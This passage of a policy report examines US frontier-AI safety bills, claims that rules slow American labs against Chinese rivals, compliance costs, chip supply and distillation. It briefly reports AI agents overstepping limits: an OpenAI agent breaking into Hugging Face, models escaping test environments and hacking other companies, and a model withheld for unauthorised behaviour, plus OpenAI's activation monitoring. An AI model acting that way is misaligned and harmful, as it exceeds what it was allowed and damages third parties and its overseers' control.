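In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out that the big American laboratories were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were eroding their commercial advantage, and suggested that legislation might be a convenient way to control the market. Sacks had made a similar accusation in July.

The timing fits a desire for protection from Chinese competitors better in OpenAI's case than in Anthropic's. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, ten months before K3, when Chinese models were less of a threat to its sales. OpenAI's position changed as Chinese models spread, but it had responded to R1, an earlier cheap Chinese rival, by asking for fewer state rules. If OpenAI simply wanted protection from such rivals, it took more than a year after R1 to seek it through regulation.

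The charge also depends on the rules hurting Chinese developers more than American ones. A duty to publish safety plans or wait for tests does the opposite, because OpenAI has to spend time and money complying while Moonshot is mostly unaffected. A ban on Chinese models would protect the American companies directly, but that is a separate policy.

Safety rules could more easily protect OpenAI and Anthropic from other American companies. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines all offer open-weight models. If a law requires developers to monitor a model after release, or makes them pay for damage it does, a company that has given its weights away faces a risk it cannot control. OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how customers use their models because the models run on servers the two companies control. Such a law might be justified, since an open release is harder to undo, but it would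 help the companies that sell closed models.

Anthropic has long said that it will push for tough regulation even when this harms its own interests. In June it proposed letting the government block models that failed independent tests. In October, a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers leaked. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft made Anthropic's claim "ring hollow". Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and wrote that it would arguably make blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

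Critics have accused Anthropic of wanting either rules strong enough to shut out rivals or rules too weak to restrain Anthropic itself. Both aims could serve a large company, but they would lead to different bills, and the October draft fits Hashim's complaint better than Stokel-Walker's.

Advocacy groups concluded that companies should not write the standards. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They wanted the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, and they opposed trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The letter cites that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, and does not mention China.

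### Congress in September

Many proposals were circulating by then, but few were advancing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Senator John Kennedy, who had asked Altman for ideas in 2023, was preparing a "kill switch" bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and that no vote was scheduled. In the House, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

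John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said on 15 September that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". He treated competition as a limit on how Congress should write a rule, not as a reason to have none. The more useful reading of his condition is that a rule's burden should be too small to change who leads, since "in any way", taken literally, would exclude nearly every rule, even one that only required incident reports. A reporting duty could meet that condition, though a long approval process might not.

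The administration had meanwhile built something close to its own approval process. Its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, which the White House did not publish, is dated 31 July, two weeks after Sacks warned that approving models before release was "how you lose the AI race". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement de facto licensing and noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The exemption would help them compete with Qwen and Kimi, but it excludes from review models that cannot be recalled once released.

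### The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills

By 4 December there were three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | What developers would have to do | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised by Representative Lori Trahan | Submit to evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
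| MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff | Get approval before releasing an advanced model | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Meet government safety standards, report incidents and accept liability for unintended actions against third parties | Government evaluators inside the companies |

Jay Obernolte and Trahan led the original FRONTIER Act as a bipartisan bill, but Obernolte had not joined the revised version by December. In 2025 he had defended the moratorium on state laws as a way to force a federal law. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July text would require large developers to publish and follow a plan covering catastrophic risks, the security of model weights, incidents, and decisions about release and internal use. The department would have 180 days to set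 minimum requirements for the plans and write rules for licensing the outside verifiers.

The SAFE AI draft goes furthest, as it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, or require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the current pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

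None of the three could control a Chinese developer as it would an American one. The stated purpose in the July text of the House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* covers AI in "interstate and foreign commerce", so the law might apply to a Chinese company that sells in America and passes the bill's size thresholds. But Beijing is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside Moonshot, which can publish its weights from China anyway. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that in that case controls work only at the right chokepoints. A rule could plausibly apply to American cloud companies that host Chinese models, though it would miss anyone who runs the models on their own servers.

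The government can at least measure foreign models without regulating them. FAI, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to fund CAISI's comparisons of the capabilities of American and foreign models and leave enforcement to other officials.

### How Chinese models figure in the arguments over the bills

Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer did not mention China when they explained the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs said companies were writing their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Maloy, the only Republican of the three, wanted developers to show they had done their homework. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on how good the next Chinese model is, but it gives no answer to people who fear losing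 the lead to China.

The fear of losing the lead to China is most reasonable when applied to the limits on growth. If such a limit halved the speed of American progress while China's stayed the same, a six-month lead would be gone in a year. But the House chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. To the extent that they are right, slower American progress would slow the Chinese developers too.

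The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) starts from the claim that Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open-weight models, and proposes a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability, for American developers who release them. This would conflict with the SAFE AI draft, which would make developers pay for harm their models cause to third parties. If liability led Meta or Nvidia to stop publishing weights, companies like Airbnb would probably download even more Chinese models, and American victims would struggle to sue the developers of those models. Congress could reduce that risk by exempting less dangerous models, since a company can summarise support calls with a model that cannot write a cyberattack.

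## Do safety rules slow developers down?

President Trump rescinded the federal requirement to report safety tests on the day DeepSeek released R1. From then until 1 January 2026, no American safety rule for frontier models was in force. It is therefore hard to blame such rules for the Chinese models released in 2025, and not much easier to blame them for those released in 2026.

### Which rules were in force

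| Rival release | Date | American safety rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | Biden's reporting duty, which ended that day |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | None. Newsom had signed SB 53, but it had not taken effect |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | SB 53, for less than four months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | SB 53, for six and a half months. The June export controls on Anthropic's models had ended |

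Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's duties for general-purpose models had already applied since August 2025 to American companies that sold there. An argument blaming regulation for Kimi K2 Thinking would therefore have been stronger against the EU's rules than against California's.

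A rule can slow developers down before it exists only if they anticipate it. For example, a company might postpone a project that a pending bill would make expensive. Evidence of this would be a named project and a date, which Andreessen Horowitz's account of R1 did not give.

V4 is also poor evidence against SB 53, even though it appeared after the law took effect. CAISI judged V4 to be eight months behind, and SB 53 had been in force for less than half of that time. The law did not stop OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, among other models. OpenAI might have released them sooner without the law.

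A rival release can show how long domestic developers could be delayed without losing their lead. In coding, that may have been only weeks when K3 was released. This is a good reason to ask how long a proposed rule would delay them, which depends mostly on whether it requires paperwork, tests or permission.

### Paperwork

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated that the bill would cost the state's Department of Justice about $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, including the cost of eight staff. It did not estimate the cost to developers. The version it analysed required outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not.

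The most useful official estimate is for a federal rule, proposed but never finished by the Biden administration, that would have required quarterly reports on the most advanced models and computing clusters. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total and the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. That works out to 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies, or about eight weeks of one person's time, and 1,000 hours each if there were only five.

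The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that 5,000 hours was much too low. They may be right, because agencies are bad at making these estimates. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart asked three chatbots to play a compliance officer and got first-year estimates of 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. He treats these as a rough check, and they can't support much more than that, because they were guesses about work that nobody had done.

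The highest dollar figure he quotes is from Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. The official estimate of 333 hours would cost about $34,000 at $101 an hour, the wage for lawyers that California's economists used in costing another rule. Wan's estimate is 17 to 24 times that amount.

Even $815,500 is a small expense for a frontier developer. It is 0.16 percent of $500 million, the annual revenue above which SB 53's heavier duties apply, and just under 3 percent of the roughly $30 million it cost to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training runs have become much more expensive since then.

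Some employees can write while others train the model, so eight weeks of writing does not delay a model by eight weeks. SB 53 requires the report on a new model by the day of release, so a late report could delay a launch, but probably only by days.

Some of the work of complying with different safety rules also overlaps. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a single framework explaining how its practices fit both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It also said that some of its internal practices went beyond what the law required. Companies often make this claim about themselves, but if it is true, SB 53 mostly required OpenAI to write down what it was already doing.

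### Testing and permission

*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order gives the government no power to approve or block a launch, according to *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026).

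The first big test came within four weeks. On 26 June OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request (The News International, *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting*, 2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government approved about 20 partners by name to use the model, that CAISI ran more tests, and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer the agency's questions. By 8 July the Commerce Department had cleared a wide release.

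The delay lasted about 12 days. This delay and the two weeks that Anthropic's Fable 5 spent offline in June are the best evidence of how much American government review slows a frontier developer. The administration responsible for both had promised to remove such burdens.

| Duty | A figure for its burden | Effect on the release date |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 333 hours a year per company, an estimate that industry disputes | Little or none |
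| Testing | Up to 30 days under the June order | Days or weeks, and less if the tests run alongside the developer's own |
| Permission | 12 days for GPT-5.6; about six months for Baidu's Ernie Bot in China | As long as officials take, unless the law sets a deadline |

If every American frontier model had to wait the full 30 days, the eight-month lead CAISI estimated would shrink by about an eighth, leaving the best publicly available model more than 30 weeks ahead. A three-month lead would fall to two months. A five-week lead, about what K3's coding rankings implied, would fall to less than a week, and a small overrun would eliminate it. GPT-5.6's 12-day wait would have used up about 5 percent of the eight-month lead but a third of the five-week one.

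A 30-day delay before release shrinks a developer's lead in the products customers can buy. It shrinks the research lead much less, because the developer can keep using the model during the delay, including to build the next one. A rule that made the company stop training would shrink the research lead more.

### Delays the laboratories chose

OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, although no law required it to. After its agent broke into Hugging Face in July, the company halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release.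 The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that time. The company wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that use more computing power. The monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use to generate text. It adds less to OpenAI's total computing use. For example, if monitored work made up 30 percent of that total, the monitoring would add about 6 percent.

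In late September OpenAI withheld a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most about two months. The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

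Safety work takes time, although supporters of safety rules sometimes suggest that it is almost no burden. At OpenAI, isolating research systems, monitoring models and withholding one that misbehaved all took time. A law that required the same of everyone would slow down any company that wasn't already doing it.

OpenAI's delays are also awkward for people who say that rules would lose the race. While K3 was on sale, OpenAI accepted delays far longer than any SB 53 is known to have caused, because it judged the risks of going faster to be worse than the delays. Some of the lost time came from the accident itself. A rule requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests properly before July might have saved it weeks, although there is no way to know whether regulators would have thought to write one.

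A company that slows down alone also risks losing customers to American competitors, so it has a reason to want the same limits for everyone. On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. A rule that delays OpenAI, Anthropic and Google equally puts them at a disadvantage only against developers it does not cover.

### Computing power

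If rules explain so little, other factors must explain the size of American models' lead. The best-measured difference is in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, one of China's largest AI data centres has the capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI put that at about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 has the capacity of well over a million H100s.

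Horinger had the equivalent of 19,000 H100s in March 2026, and Epoch AI expects it to have 141,000 by early 2028. That would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's 2026 capacity. These figures are estimates based partly on satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and comparing two sites doesn't show how much capacity each country has. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, and a company like Moonshot may train its models elsewhere.

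Chip production supports the same conclusion. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (fast memory stacked next to the processor), which export controls make hard for Huawei to get. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a total advantage in computing power of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028.

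Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its whole domestic supply of memory in 2028, it would have about as much memory as Nvidia but only about 11 percent of Nvidia's computing output, because each gigabyte would support less computing. Smuggling finished Nvidia chips, which Gregory Allen had described to Congress, avoids this problem.

Chinese developers have good reason to want the American chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, badly documented and unstable, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years. Developers can still train on Chinese chips, at a higher cost.

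US decisions on chip exports could therefore change the US lead over China far more than any reporting duty. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Council wants to keep the export controls, but even if its estimate is off by half, a politician who fears losing the AI race should care more about chip exports than about SB 53.

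The lag that CAISI and others have measured is shorter than the difference in computing power alone would suggest. If costs fall fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 20 months to match what the leader can do today, since 4 raised to the power of 20/12 is about 10. America had about ten times China's AI computing capacity in the period Abiri studied, but the lag has averaged seven or eight months. The comparison is crude, because what matters is how much computing power goes into one model, and American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. Still, it suggests that Chinese developers have found ways to catch up that need less computing power.

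Chinese developers' progress is due partly to skilled engineers, like those who adapted DeepSeek's methods to slower chips, and partly to money. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers are withstanding heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Repealing an American safety rule would not change the engineers' skill or the state support.

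### Distillation

American companies have accused Chinese companies of using a third method, distillation. OpenAI had suspected DeepSeek of it since R1. In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through third-party services that hid the source of the requests.

Anthropic published more detail that month. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The totals were very uneven:

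| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 |

DeepSeek, the company that American officials mention most, accounted for about 1 percent. Anthropic can count the questions and see what they were about, but it cannot see what a Chinese company did with the answers or how much worse that company's model would have been without them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it was accusing.

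In the foreword to a November report by the House Homeland Security Committee, the House chairmen cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to copy American models' capabilities. The report also finds that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models. Those firms presumably sold the data, so theft may not fully account for the Chinese models' capabilities.

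DeepSeek has denied part of this. When *Nature* reviewed its paper on R1 in 2025, the company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model, V3, had trained on web pages, some containing text from OpenAI's models. The same is true of most recent models, including American ones. The denial covers R1 but not what Anthropic reported a year later.

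Both sides could be right, if distillation made little difference to R1 but more to later models. The size of its effect matters for the argument about rules, because a company that learns from American models cannot start until it can use them. A rule that delays a release therefore delays that company too. If half of a rival's progress in catching up with a model depended on access to it, a 30-day wait would shorten the developer's lead by about 15 days. Distillation is therefore little reason to release models faster, though it is a reason to check who is opening accounts.

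### Where rules could do real damage

Most of the evidence that safety rules cost developers little concerns a few very rich companies and one fairly light state law. Abiri's broader evidence comes from other industries, and includes a review of environmental regulation that found generally small effects on competitiveness. Neither is much help in predicting what the next rule will cost a start-up.

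Some rules cost small companies a lot. California's state economists expected new privacy rules on automated decisions to require up to 360 hours of programming per business in the first year, at a cost of up to $32,810. In a two-person company, that is nine weeks of one founder's time. Rinehart points out that small businesses often have to hire outsiders. At the $395 an hour he quotes for some contract engineers, 360 hours would cost about $142,000. His highest estimate of the rules' cost across the economy is $210 billion over ten years.

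The privacy rules are not safety rules as this report defines them, and the privacy law covers about 52,000 businesses, while the federal reporting rule would have covered at most 15. But many of the state AI bills that OpenAI and Adam Thierer counted are more like the privacy rules than like SB 53, so a founder who complains about those bills may be right.

SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the later law focused on duties at the point of release and capped fines at $1 million per violation. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum fine for a second violation falls from $30 million to $1 million.

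A company that releases its model's weights worries more about liability for what strangers do with the model than about the fine. That liability could lead it not to release the weights at all, a loss that would not show up in a count of weeks of delay. Losing an open release would also matter more than a short delay to a closed model, because Chinese developers are already ahead in open weights.

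Uncertainty can be worse for developers than a strict rule, because they can plan around a 30-day test with published criteria but not around a review that is requested days before launch and ends when officials are satisfied. The June review was supposed to be voluntary, but Hess (2026), in *OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*, reported that the industry worried it was "not so voluntary after all". This complaint is about federal officials rather than the states, and a clear law would partly address it.

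Investors may also react to rules that do not exist yet. In January 2026, California's Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed a proposed ballot measure to create a commission overseeing some frontier AI companies. It expected the commission to cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, most of it recovered through fees and penalties. The office wrote that companies might change their research or investment plans in response, but that this was uncertain.

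Another concern is that state laws differ. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Trump's December 2025 order, which warned of "50 discordant" standards. The differences are modest so far, since New York amended its law to resemble California's. But Cooley lists additions in New York's law on incidents, ownership, penalties and oversight, and a new state office can write further rules, so the two laws could diverge.

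If all fifty states required separate reports, and each took the 333 hours that the Commerce Department estimated for its own rule, a developer would spend 16,650 hours a year on them, the work of about eight full-time employees. At $101 an hour, that would cost $1.7 million, which is wasteful but would not make a company with $500 million in revenue lose its lead.

Requiring separate approval from all fifty states would be far more damaging. Even if every state reviewed a model at the same time, a national release would have to wait for the slowest review. If each state independently had a 2 percent chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Neither California nor New York requires approval, but none of the three federal bills pending in December 2026 would stop another state from requiring it.
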